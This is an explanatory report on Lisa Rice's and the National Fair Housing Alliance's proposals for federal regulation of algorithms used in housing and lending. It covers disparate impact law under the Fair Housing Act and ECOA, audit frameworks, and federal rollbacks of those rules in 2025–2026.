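# Lisa Rice's calls for federal AI regulation and civil rights protections in AI policy

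## Lisa Rice and the civil rights law behind her proposals

Lisa Rice is president and chief executive of the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., that works against discrimination in housing and lending. Since at least 2021 she has told Congress that software now makes or shapes many housing decisions, including which tenants a landlord accepts, which borrowers a bank approves, what a house is worth and what its insurance costs. She wants federal law and federal regulators to require companies to test these systems for discrimination, and to replace them when a fairer one would do the same job. She bases most of her case on two statutes, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. She also relies on the legal doctrine of disparate impact, which the Trump administration has been working to remove from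 federal regulations since 2025.

### From credit scores to a team on AI

Rice worked in local enforcement, running the fair housing centre in Toledo, Ohio, before she joined NFHA. She helped draft the part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law that set up a fair lending office inside the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). She succeeded Shanna Smith as head of NFHA in 2018, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Lisa Rice Named Chief at NFHA* (2018).

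The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), founded in 1988, is in part a trade association with more than 170 member organisations. Many members are local non-profits that take complaints from people who think a landlord, lender or agent has discriminated against them. Those groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, according to NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). That total excludes complaints to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which declined to share its data for the first time since the annual report began in 1996. NFHA also trains and advises companies, lobbies, and brings lawsuits in its own name.

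In *AI Innovation Explored* (2024), her July testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, Rice listed early NFHA settlements with Prudential, State Farm, Nationwide and Allstate over automated systems. At the time of those cases, NFHA was challenging credit scoring, insurance scoring, underwriting and pricing models. In 2016 and 2018, fair housing and civil rights groups challenged Facebook over an advertising system that let advertisers exclude African-American, Hispanic or Asian-American audiences but not white ones. In a 2019 settlement with NFHA and others, Facebook agreed to rebuild the platform so that advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could not discriminate by race, sex, age, disability or other protected characteristics.

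Rice says this litigation persuaded NFHA to set up its own AI team. Michael Akinwumi, a data scientist, leads the team, which includes engineers, policy specialists and lawyers. They work on methods for making automated decisions fairer, privacy, explanations for consumers, reliability, and when a person should decide instead of a machine.

NFHA defines AI broadly, as any computerised mechanism that finds patterns in data, analyses data by logic or fixed rules, or generates new patterns. This includes the credit scoring algorithm that Fair, Isaac and Company built in 1958. Rice says the definition is broad so that new rules do not miss the systems that lenders and landlords already use. The breadth matters when reading her evidence about "AI", because much of it concerns credit scores, pricing formulas and tenant screening, and much less concerns chatbots and the language models behind them.

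### Why she calls AI a civil rights frontier

Rice calls AI "the new civil and human rights frontier", mostly because of the data used to train it. A model that forecasts who will repay a loan learns from records of who repaid in the past. If discrimination shaped those records, the model can perpetuate its effects without anyone intending it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Housing*, her January 2024 testimony to a Senate housing subcommittee, Rice described how unequal access to banks and unfair lending affect credit scores. Mainstream banks cluster in mostly white neighbourhoods, while payday lenders, subprime lenders and cheque cashers cluster in communities of colour. These businesses often do not report good payment behaviour to the credit bureaus, whose files feed the scoring models, so a borrower can repay on time for years without it helping their score. By Rice's figure, roughly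 a third of Black and Latino people have no credit score at all. Rice also said that lenders steered many creditworthy borrowers of colour into subprime loans on abusive terms, and that more of those borrowers ended up facing debt collectors. Their credit files show the collection action but not the steering. Borrowers whom lenders unfairly turn away also have to apply elsewhere, which adds inquiries to their files and lowers their scores further.

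Software that estimates house prices has a similar weakness because it relies on recent sales of comparable homes nearby. In neighbourhoods with a history of segregation and redlining (marking whole districts as bad risks because of who lived there), those prices may already be too low. "The inequality is automated," Rice told Time magazine.

The account describes a plausible mechanism, but it does not establish how much bias any particular model contains. It also leaves open how to treat a factor that is accurate but tainted by discrimination. A record of missed payments, for example, may predict default quite well even where discrimination helped cause the missed payments. Rice does not conclude that lenders should give up on models. In her 2023 statement to a Senate forum on AI, she argued that the mathematics behind automated systems can also be used to find and correct their biases,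 and she compared this to scientists using a deadly virus to make a vaccine against it. A company's legal duty to address a biased model depends on which statute applies.

### The two statutes

The Fair Housing Act and ECOA overlap on mortgages and diverge nearly everywhere else.

| | Fair Housing Act (1968) | ECOA (1974) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Sale, rental and financing of homes, and related activities | Any aspect of a credit transaction, by any creditor |
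| Protected characteristics | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability, familial status (broadly, having children at home) | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age; also income from public assistance and good-faith use of consumer credit rights |
| Who writes the rules | HUD | CFPB, through Regulation B |
| Main federal enforcers | HUD and the Justice Department | CFPB, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission |

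Bank supervisors such as the Federal Reserve check the lenders they oversee for compliance with both laws. Private parties can also sue, which is how NFHA brings its cases. Mortgage lenders are subject to both laws, landlords choosing tenants mainly to the first, and credit card companies to the second.

According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), ECOA at first barred discrimination only by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, age and other characteristics in 1976. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the regulations under ECOA until 2011, when Dodd-Frank transferred that authority to the CFPB.

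Lawyers have generally used two methods to prove discrimination under these statutes. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A claimant has to show only the different treatment, not prejudice or a wish to harm anyone, so the term people often use for it, "intentional discrimination", is slightly misleading. Rice gives the example of a model that includes race as a variable.

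Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a policy that is neutral on its face. The idea comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer's good intentions do not excuse hiring tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources* reproduces this passage from the ruling. Disparate impact is usually the relevant doctrine for automated systems. Few lenders today would feed race into a model, but a model can produce a racial gap from hundreds of variables even if none of them is race.

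### The disparate impact test, step by step

Rice's July 2024 testimony briefly lists what makes a policy unlawful under the test. Her example is a mortgage model that uses an applicant's arrest record, although arrests do not predict default. HUD's 2013 regulation under the Fair Housing Act, which HUD (2026) has proposed to withdraw, also specifies what each side must prove.

The claimant must first identify a policy, here the use of arrest records, and show that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The policy is neutral on its face because the model treats everyone's arrests alike. Rice expects a disproportionate effect because police often concentrate on people of colour, and she cites the Justice Department's investigation of the police in Ferguson, Missouri. In court, a claimant would need more direct evidence about the model, with figures showing that the arrest variable causes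 applicants of colour to lose loans or pay more for them.

The lender may then answer that the policy serves a legitimate interest, such as forecasting default. Under HUD's regulation, the lender must prove that the practice is necessary to that interest, and a variable that carries no information about default cannot be necessary to forecasting it. The lender therefore loses at this step in Rice's example, and there is no need to consider alternatives.

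If arrests did help a little in predicting default, the lender would have a defence. But the claimant could still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) exists, meaning another policy or model that serves the same legitimate purpose with less harm to the protected group. In a hypothetical example, the lender's model approves 70 of every 100 white applicants and 55 of every 100 Black applicants. A second model uses rent payment history instead of arrests, approves 70 and 61, and forecasts default equally well, so it is an LDA. If it forecast default much worse, the lender could keep the first model because, as Rice puts it, the law does not require companies to sacrifice legitimate business needs. The test sets no numerical threshold for how much worse the forecasts would have to be.

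Even the fairer model in this illustration leaves a gap of nine approvals in every hundred, but that gap does not by itself break the law. Rice states, "Disparities alone are not sufficient to impose disparate impact liability." A lender may lawfully keep using a model that has a sound business purpose and no workable alternative, however uneven the results.

NFHA made the same argument against Prudential years before machine learning became a common concern. It alleged that the insurer's scoring system made Black customers pay more for homeowners insurance than proper risk factors could explain, and NFHA's expert devised a less discriminatory alternative. Prudential settled, so the case ended without a verdict on these claims.

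In Connecticut, CoreLogic's tenant screening software played a part in stopping a mother from moving her disabled son into her flat, because of an arrest that had never led to a conviction. A federal trial court held in 2023 that CoreLogic was not liable, and the case went to appeal. The company that sells a screening tool and the landlord who relies on it are separate defendants, so a good argument against one may fail against the other. Rice warns lenders and landlords that using somebody else's model does not protect them from liability.

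### What the Supreme Court has decided

Disparate impact doctrine is more firmly established under the Fair Housing Act than under the other statute. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that claimants may bring disparate impact claims under the Act. The Act makes it unlawful to "make unavailable" a home because of race or another protected characteristic, and the majority read those words to cover a policy's consequences as well as its motive. The Court also limited such claims by requiring that a claimant who shows a statistical gap also identify a policy that caused it. Rice's remark about disparities is consistent with that holding.

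The Court did not decide the question for ECOA then and has not since. ECOA forbids a creditor to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed characteristics and has no phrase comparable to "make unavailable". The argument for disparate impact under ECOA has drawn on the statute's legislative history. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a creditor's practices, and it named *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve Board relied on that history when it wrote an "effects test" into Regulation B in 1977. Committee reports carry less legal weight than statutory text, but lenders were subject to the rule for almost fifty years, until the CFPB issued a final rule removing it in April 2026. NFHA has sued to overturn the change.

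The practical difference is smaller for mortgage lenders. The CFPB's rule leaves the Fair Housing Act unchanged, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes, so a claimant can still challenge a mortgage model for its discriminatory effects. As of August 2026, HUD was still proposing to withdraw its own regulation, which would leave the details of the test to judges but could not undo the 2015 decision. Protection is weaker for credit unrelated to housing, such as car loans and credit cards, where a claimant can rely only on ECOA.

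### Model risk management

Rice also draws on model risk management, a part of bank supervision that began outside civil rights law. It is the set of controls that bank regulators expect lenders to apply to the models they rely on. A bank documents how a model works and its purpose, has it checked by people who did not build it, and keeps comparing its forecasts with actual results. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this in 2011 out of concern that a bank can lose a great deal of money by trusting a bad model. Rice wants regulators to count discriminatory outcomes among the failures that a lender's controls should catch. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, set some precedent for this in 2022 when it explicitly addressed fairness in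 a bulletin on managing AI models. Bank examiners can ask to see a lender's tests before anyone has complained, which is useful because rejected applicants seldom know which variable led to the decision. This approach does little for renters, because bank examiners do not supervise landlords.

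## What Rice asks of regulators and Congress

In *Equitable Algorithms*, her May testimony to a House task force, Rice (2021) urged companies and regulators to look for bias at every phase of an algorithm's life, from the choice of data to the monitoring of the finished system. She also wanted thorough testing, fair housing training for the people who build and supervise models, more diversity in technology jobs and more public data on mortgages. Her requests to Congress were small and did not yet include an AI law. She asked it to encourage agencies to release the mortgage data and to have its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), review how well regulators police AI bias. GAO had last reviewed regulators' fair lending work in 1996.

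In the autumn of 2023, Rice expanded her requests in *Written Statement of Ms. Lisa Rice* (Rice, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum on AI. She repeated most of the 2021 list and added a call for comprehensive legislation. In January 2024, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2024) made that call the headline of a press release. Rice presented the fullest version of her requests to the House Financial Services Committee in July 2024. It included a legal duty on companies to search for less discriminatory alternatives and to replace discriminatory systems, neither of which she had asked for in 2021.

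Rice argues that models must be tested for bias routinely and before anyone complains, largely because rejected applicants cannot see inside them and a company's own modellers may miss bias that they are not looking for or do not know how to find. Regulators have the power to look, but Rice says they let biased credit scoring and pricing systems run for decades without detecting the problem.

### Powers that regulators already have

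At an NFHA symposium in January 2024, Rice asked the heads of the federal financial regulators about AI oversight. She told a Senate subcommittee later that month that each had said existing laws already govern many aspects of AI. Most of what she asks of regulators therefore requires no new legislation.

Rice wants federal regulators to say publicly that discrimination by AI is illegal. The Justice Department, the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said so in a joint statement in 2023. In July 2024, Rice asked the remaining agencies, including HUD and the bank supervisors, to do the same immediately and to make clear that the law also covers models from outside vendors.

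She also wants examiners to act when they find that a lender has weak controls against discrimination. They can start with a written notice of a matter requiring attention. The agency can go further by reaching a non-public agreement with the lender, referring a pattern of discrimination to the Justice Department, or bringing a public enforcement action. Rice asked agencies to publish the problems they find, when possible, so that other lenders can learn from them.

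Rice asked the agencies to state which testing methods they would accept. Without that guidance, a lender told to test its model has to decide whether to measure approvals, errors, interest rates or all of them. The choice can change the result, because a model can approve Black and white applicants at equal rates and still make more mistakes about one group than the other. The lender also has to decide how large a gap should prompt a search for another model.

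In March 2021, the CFPB, the Federal Reserve and three other financial regulators asked for public comments on banks' use of AI. Rice objected that they had put their fair lending questions at the end, separate from topics such as explainability, as if discrimination had little to do with whether a model works properly. NFHA and other groups sent a response that July. Three years later, she complained that the agencies had received plenty of comments but still had not issued guidance. She said they had been in "learning mode" for some time. Stephen Hayes, a civil rights lawyer, had used the same phrase about them at a House Financial Services Committee hearing in May 2021 (*Equitable Algorithms*, 2021).

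Some companies at that hearing wanted guidance too. Dave Girouard, chief executive of the lending platform Upstart, said his company had worked with the CFPB from 2015 on how to measure bias in its model and in 2017 received a letter giving it some regulatory comfort. He did not think the arrangement could scale to a whole industry and wanted legislation or rulemaking to standardise the tests. Kareem Saleh, founder of the fairness software company FairPlay, said lenders fear that if they search for a fairer model, somebody will use the search as evidence that they knew the old one was biased. He wanted policymakers to ease that fear for lenders that search thoroughly. Rice's July 2024 proposals would make the search compulsory but include no such protection.

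Rice's testimony mentions steps the agencies had taken in the meantime: CFPB guidance on explaining credit denials, HUD guidance on tenant screening and online advertising, and a new rule on automated home valuations. Her complaint is specifically that lenders still lacked official guidance on how to test an underwriting model for discrimination.

Staffing may be the harder problem. Rice told senators that NFHA "had to comb the globe" for someone to lead its AI team, and found him in Canada. At the same hearing, Senator Mike Rounds noted that JPMorgan alone had reported hiring 900 data scientists and 600 machine learning engineers. Rice wants agencies to have money to hire and train people who can investigate such a company's models, and to get their own AI tools. Without those people and tools, an examiner may have to rely on the bank's own account of its test results.

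### Purpose, Process and Monitoring

In 2022 Rice, Michael Akinwumi and Snigdha Sharma published *Purpose, Process, and Monitoring*, NFHA's framework for auditing algorithms in housing and lending. Rice outlined it to the Senate subcommittee in January 2024. Tenant screening is a useful case for testing the framework.

The auditor first asks what problem the company wants to solve and whether it needs an algorithm at all. For example, a landlord might predict whether an applicant will pay the rent just as well by checking the applicant's payment history with their last landlord.

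**Process.** If an algorithm does make sense, the auditor examines the data, how the developers built the model, its accuracy and the harm it could do. The auditor would have hard questions about tenant screening tools, because the CFPB reported in 2022 that tenant reports contained outdated and wrong information and left out applicants' past rent payments. Developers must also look for less discriminatory alternatives at this stage, while the design is still easy to change.

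The audit continues after release because a model that works at first may stop working as applicants, rents and the records it uses change.

Rice's outline contains no numerical pass mark. It tells a company where to look, and leaves open how much disparity is too much.

Rice's July 2024 testimony describes three points at which developers can reduce a disparity once they find one. Two of these are correcting the data before training and changing the objective used during training. Instead of minimising only prediction error, *E*, a developer can minimise *E* + *λD*, where *D* measures the gap between groups and *λ* sets how much that gap counts. When *λ* is zero, the gap has no effect on training. Raising *λ* reduces the gap but somewhat increases the error, so a developer can train many versions and compare them. Whether such searches find fairer models with little loss of accuracy is an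 empirical question.

The last option is to adjust the finished model's output, often by setting different cut-off scores for different groups. Rice recommends this for older systems that a company cannot easily retrain. But separate cut-offs for racial groups would be disparate treatment by her own definition, a conflict she did not address.

### Lending on rent and cash flow

Rice expects AI to benefit people as well as avoid harming them. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence is Necessary for Promoting Inclusive Economic Growth*, Rice (2025) argues that responsible AI can widen access to homeownership and business opportunities, and rejects the idea that some people must lose for others to gain. Her main example is credit for people who have no ordinary credit score or an inaccurate one. She said in 2021 that almost 40 per cent of Black adults in Detroit had no usable credit record.

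Many of these people pay rent every month. Rice cites 2018 Urban Institute research which, in her summary, found that borrowers who had not missed a housing payment for two years went on to pay their mortgages on time for the next three. She also cites research by the non-profit FinRegLab, which suggests that cash-flow data, the record of money entering and leaving a bank account, can predict risk better than traditional scores alone. Lenders could then rely less on credit scores, loan size relative to the home's value, and debt relative to income. Rice says all three reflect wealth more than willingness or ability to repay. That seems right about the size of a deposit, but less so about debt relative to income, which fairly directly affects what a borrower can afford.

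More data does not always help. Melissa Koide, who runs FinRegLab, told the 2021 hearing that machine learning seemed to widen access in some studies of ordinary credit bureau data, but studies that added other data found mixed or even negative effects. Lenders also observe repayment only among the people they approve, so a model learns little about those they turn away, and rent records cannot fill that gap.

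In 2021 Rice proposed an experiment to deal with this. Lenders would make loans to a fraction of the applicants they would normally decline, and share the losses by an agreed formula. The results would show how often lenders' usual refusals are mistaken, and would provide real data for future models on people whose outcomes can now only be estimated. She did not repeat the proposal in July 2024.

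Rice also hopes AI can help outside lending, by reading thousands of local zoning codes and picking out rules that keep housing scarce or segregated, such as large minimum lot sizes or a requirement that newcomers be related to a resident.

### The Blueprint and the executive order

The White House had already adopted much of the same agenda by the time Rice called for legislation. Its October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. To prevent discrimination, it advised designers to use representative data, avoid proxies for race and other protected characteristics, and test for disparities before and after release. It also recommended independent evaluation, with results made public where possible.

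President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three days after the date on Rice's Senate statement. He encouraged the CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to require the companies they regulate to check underwriting models and automated valuations for bias. He could only encourage the two agencies because they set their own rules. He directed HUD to issue guidance on tenant screening and housing advertising, which it did in spring 2024.

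Rice told the House committee that NFHA had "advocated for and contributed to" both documents. In 2023 she also listed the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework as work NFHA had a part in. She did not say which passages came from NFHA.

In 2023 Rice wanted Congress to base a statute on the Blueprint, and her July 2024 list follows its five principles closely, in places almost word for word. The Blueprint was non-binding, so a renter could not sue over a breach. The executive order could direct federal agencies, but it could not give a tenant new rights against a landlord, and a later president could revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025. Rice gave broader reasons for legislation, saying that the United States was falling behind other countries, that existing law had loopholes, and that civil rights groups lacked the resources to police the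 technology themselves.

### What a federal statute would require

In 2021 Rice used the European Union's proposed AI Act as her model for regulation. The proposal classed systems that evaluate creditworthiness as high-risk and would require their providers to meet standards on data, human oversight and monitoring before selling them. She acknowledged critics' objections that it relied too much on companies assessing themselves and gave individuals no right to sue. The EU has since adopted the Act but has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

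Rice's own proposal mainly calls for companies to regularly audit their systems, search for less discriminatory alternatives, and replace discriminatory systems with fairer ones. HUD's 2013 regulation required the claimant to prove that a better alternative existed, usually without having built the model or seen its data. Rice would require the company to search first and to repeat the search regularly.

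She did not say how often companies must search, who would check the results, whether a small landlord would have the same duties as a national bank, or how large a loss of accuracy would justify keeping an existing model. Her description of current law, under which companies need not sacrifice legitimate business needs, suggests that she would allow a defence based on lost accuracy, but a statute would have to include it explicitly.

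Rice also wants explanations that people can act on. A useful notice would show applicants, in plain language, what they could do to get a different answer, since telling them that a score was too low doesn't help much. Vanessa Perry, a business professor who testified alongside Rice in January 2024, suggested that a model could show a rejected applicant how much debt to pay off or how much to save.

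Rice wants Congress to declare that consumers own their personal data and may decide how, where and when companies use it. Companies would collect only what they need, and people who opted out would not lose access to housing or credit. Some of these proposals are in tension with her others. Lenders need more data to score people without credit histories, and auditors need to know or estimate applicants' race to find a racial gap. Rice would keep race out of the decision but allow its use in testing. To protect privacy, she suggests techniques such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that results reveal little about any one person. She asks Congress to balance privacy against these needs for data but doesn't specify exactly where the balance should lie.

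In arguing for a human alternative, Rice cited the CrowdStrike outage days before the July 2024 hearing, when a faulty update from the security company grounded flights, forced hospitals to cancel operations and left nurses writing prescriptions by hand. She also said that automated home valuations had an accuracy rate of only 15 per cent in some communities, and reminded senators that trained human appraisers were still available. Yet she told the House committee that traditional appraisals tend to undervalue the homes of people of colour. A right to a human decision therefore does not always lead to a fairer one. Her more fundamental remedy is to change the valuation method so that it also considers the cost of rebuilding the house and relies less on the sale prices of neighbouring homes.

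Finally, Rice wants the government to release more data on individual loans and appraisals, with personal details removed, so that outsiders can look for discrimination. She has asked for this in all her main testimony since 2021, and it would be one of the easier requests to meet.

In January 2024, Rice discussed two gaps in current law. The first was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. She said Congress would have to revisit it, but gave no details. The second was rent-setting software, which recommends rents using private data that landlords feed into a shared system. A building with few enquiries may therefore raise its prices because its competitors are busy. NFHA had tried to use fair housing and antitrust law against the practice, but Rice said "we're not getting where we really need to be"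 and called for more regulation. In July she asked Congress only to "fully understand" the software's effects, and pointed to lawsuits and a Senate bill already under way.

NFHA would itself benefit from some of Rice's proposals. She asked for federal funding for civil rights organisations that work on AI, and suggested that Congress have companies use tools such as NFHA's auditing framework.

### NFHA's 2026 principles

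NFHA went further in July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA’s AI Policy Principles* (2026) is an organisational document, without Rice's name on it, that NFHA uses to judge AI bills and guide its lobbying. Some of it restates her testimony. The main differences are these:

| | Rice, July 2024 | National Fair Housing Alliance, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Companies audit their systems regularly | Independent safety audits of all AI models before deployment |
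| Liability | Using a vendor's model does not protect a lender or landlord | Developers, vendors, deployers and users each liable according to their role |
| Refusing AI | Opting out must not lead to exclusion or unfair treatment | Also no worse service and no financial penalty |
| Infrastructure | Fair access to high-speed internet | Local benefits agreed before construction of AI facilities, and no higher housing or utility costs for residents |
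| Competition | No proposal | Antitrust scrutiny of acquisitions that concentrate AI talent and capital |

NFHA would make developers liable, which addresses a problem that the CoreLogic tenant screening case exposed. It would also require accessible records of a model's training data and of how its developers built it and monitor it, so that a court could work out who was responsible. The infrastructure principle would apply to data centres, a new subject for NFHA. NFHA wants residents to lead decisions about where to put them, and opposes clustering them in underrepresented communities that do not want them.

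The audit proposal is the most ambitious and the least developed. NFHA wants "independent safety audits for all AI models, not only frontier models". Frontier models are the most capable systems from the leading laboratories. Under NFHA's broad definition of AI, the audits could cover a simple formula for sorting rental applications. In 2021 Rice had praised the European proposal for recognising that not all AI is the same and holding credit models to a higher standard. Nicholas Schmidt, who sells software for finding fairer models, similarly told senators in 2024 that a spreadsheet should not face the same oversight as an algorithm that scores millions of borrowers.

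NFHA does not say who would pay for the audits or who would be qualified to carry them out. The cost matters because another of its principles is that start-ups should not face insurmountable barriers to entry. A large bank can afford an outside audit of every model it uses, but a small company may not be able to afford one for its only product. A rule limited to decisions about housing, credit and similar matters would still cover most of the harm that Rice has described to Congress.

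## The case against disparate impact rules, and Rice's replies

Federal policy has moved away from Rice's proposals since President Trump returned to office. He revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and three months later he moved against disparate impact, the doctrine most of her case depends on. His officials have argued mainly about civil rights law in general rather than AI. The CFPB's long explanation of the new lending rule includes only a few sentences about AI, although the rule applies to every credit model.

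### How the federal rules changed

On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give enforcement a low priority and to reassess investigations, lawsuits and court settlements that relied on the doctrine, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). A president can largely decide which cases federal agencies bring, though an executive order cannot amend a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

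That September, HUD told staff to focus all their resources on cases with the strongest evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*. It also withdrew guidance that did not fit this priority, including its advice on how targeted housing advertisements can discriminate. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights regulations, according to the association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

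Between those two steps, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public which regulations were holding AI back. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) and more than thirty other groups replied in a joint letter on 26 October, asking for the return of HUD's guidance and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They also tried to build on the administration's own budget office memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, which they praised for requiring human oversight. They wanted independent bias audits, before and after release, of AI used in housing, credit and other high-stakes decisions. They also wanted federal contracts to depend on human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions.

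In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate impact regulation. HUD had issued the regulation in 2013 and rewritten it in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rewrite before it took effect, and HUD restored the original in 2023. HUD now argues that courts should work out the test themselves, citing *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. HUD allowed 30 days for comments instead of its usual 60, on the ground that the proposal changes nobody's rights or obligations. That is hard to reconcile with its other justification, which is cutting regulatory burdens. In the same document, HUD certifies that there would be "no change in burden for those involved in a challenged practice".

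Civil rights groups opposed the proposal, as did the National Association of Realtors, the trade association for real estate agents. HUD had not issued a final rule by August 2026.

The CFPB finished its rule sooner and went further. On 22 April 2026 it deleted the "effects test" from Regulation B and added a statement that ECOA does not provide for one. One industry commenter supported the deletion but advised against the statement, arguing that the question belongs to the courts, but the CFPB kept it. The rule took effect on 21 July. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to Berry (2026), *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

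In the same rule, the CFPB also narrowed Regulation B's long-standing ban on discouraging people from applying for credit because of race or another protected characteristic. The ban now covers only words and images, so it does not cover a bank's choice of where to open branches. The CFPB also restricted special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

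None of these steps repeals a statute. Disparate impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, and a borrower can still ask a judge to find that ECOA allows them. But claimants lose federal investigators who might have taken up their cases, and under ECOA they also lose the regulation their lawyers would have cited. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* similarly argues that the protections would survive HUD's proposal but become harder to enforce. ECOA claims are also harder to win because the statute protects creditors who follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

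### The argument from ECOA's wording

The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA's wording does not cover disparate impact. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that judges should read a civil rights law as covering disparate impact when its wording refers to the results of an action as well as the motive behind it, as long as that reading fits the law's purpose. The CFPB finds no such wording in ECOA, which forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on the listed grounds.

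It compares ECOA with two neighbouring provisions of the federal law against age discrimination at work. The first forbids employers to refuse to hire people, or otherwise discriminate against them, because of age. The second forbids certain practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status. In a 2005 case, four justices read the second provision to cover disparate impact and others disagreed, but justices on both sides agreed that the first does not cover it. ECOA looks much more like the first provision.

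The Fair Housing Act poses a difficulty for the CFPB. The phrase "make unavailable" appears in the section on selling and renting homes. The next section, on mortgages and other property transactions, simply forbids businesses to "discriminate" because of race and other characteristics, much as ECOA does, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it also allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained that part of its decision and that the surrounding text differs. The mortgage section has an exemption for appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the section covered only disparate treatment. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, all excuse disparate treatment, such as using age in a statistically sound scoring system. The distinction is real, but it depends heavily on the appraiser exemption, which Congress added well after it wrote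 the section, as the CFPB concedes in a footnote.

Opponents of the rule pointed out that ECOA requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far the creditor's violation "was intentional", which seems to imply that some violations are not. The CFPB answers that the phrase may only distinguish degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct. Opponents also noted that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. That is weak evidence about a law passed in 1974, since bills fail for many reasons.

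When NFHA sued over the rule, Rice said, "The statute did not change. The legal decisions did not change. Washington's commitment did." She is right about the statute, but the case law has changed more than she allows. The Supreme Court relied heavily on the law's purpose in *Griggs* and has since paid much closer attention to the wording of laws. That shift was already clear by 2015, however, and the CFPB kept the effects test for another eleven years, including all of Trump's first term.

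NFHA's general counsel, Janell Byrd-Chichester, added that courts have upheld disparate impact under ECOA, but the support from those courts is limited. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims with little discussion, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those rulings on other grounds. Two more assumed that ECOA allows such claims without deciding the question. One of these was the appeals court for the District of Columbia, which also noted that ECOA has no effects-based language. NFHA filed its case within that court's jurisdiction. A judge who starts from the statute's text could reasonably side with the CFPB, and NFHA's best answer is probably the 2015 holding on mortgage lending.

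### Whether the doctrine makes lenders weigh race

Trump's own objection is about fairness. He wrote in the order that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes", a passage that Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces. He added that disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" whenever outcomes differ between groups. HUD's proposal repeats this charge against the agency's own regulation, but the charge misdescribes the test. HUD acknowledges later in the proposal that a practice with a discriminatory effect may still be lawful if the defendant can justify it, as Rice had told Congress in 2024.

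A stronger objection is that disparate impact rules may lead lenders to make decisions because of race. A lender that fears a lawsuit over a racial gap may count its approvals by race and adjust its policies until the gap shrinks. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a 2009 employment case that the doctrine puts "a racial thumb on the scales". The CFPB also worries that a lender might drop a policy that would widen access to credit overall because of its possible effect on one group. It says this raises constitutional concerns but does not conclude that disparate impact liability is unconstitutional.

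Opponents of the rule replied that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders doing this. They also said that credit differs from university admissions, because lending to one person does not take a place from another. In their October 2025 letter, sent before the CFPB proposed its rule, NFHA and its co-signatories called the search for a less discriminatory alternative "pragmatic and common sense". They somewhat overstated current law by saying it requires the company itself to find out whether an alternative exists, which is closer to the duty Rice wants Congress to create.

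These arguments do not fully answer Scalia's objection. Suppose a lender replaces arrest records with rent history because the new model approves more Black applicants and predicts default equally well. The new model applies the same rules to every applicant regardless of race, but the lender chose it partly for its racial results. That would trouble people who object to any racial motive in choosing a rule, but not those who think discrimination happens only when a rule treats individuals differently. Rice's case is much weaker for the separate cut-off scores for each racial group that she suggested for older systems. Some special purpose credit programmes also use race openly, although Congress expressly allowed such programmes if they meet the CFPB's standards.

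The CFPB says people will still have protection against hidden discrimination. Under the new rule, a neutral factor is unlawful if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy for race, intending to help or harm people because of race. NFHA and its co-signatories had already argued in their letter that intent is often hidden or "essentially impossible to access in AI systems". There may also be no intent to find. A developer may train a model only to predict default, and the model may end up using a combination of postcode and shopping habits that closely tracks race. Disparate impact law would at least require the lender to justify the result. The CFPB replies that if ECOA leaves such cases out, Congress made that choice. That may be correct as law, but it leaves the rejected applicant without a remedy under ECOA.

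### The AI Action Plan and "woke AI"

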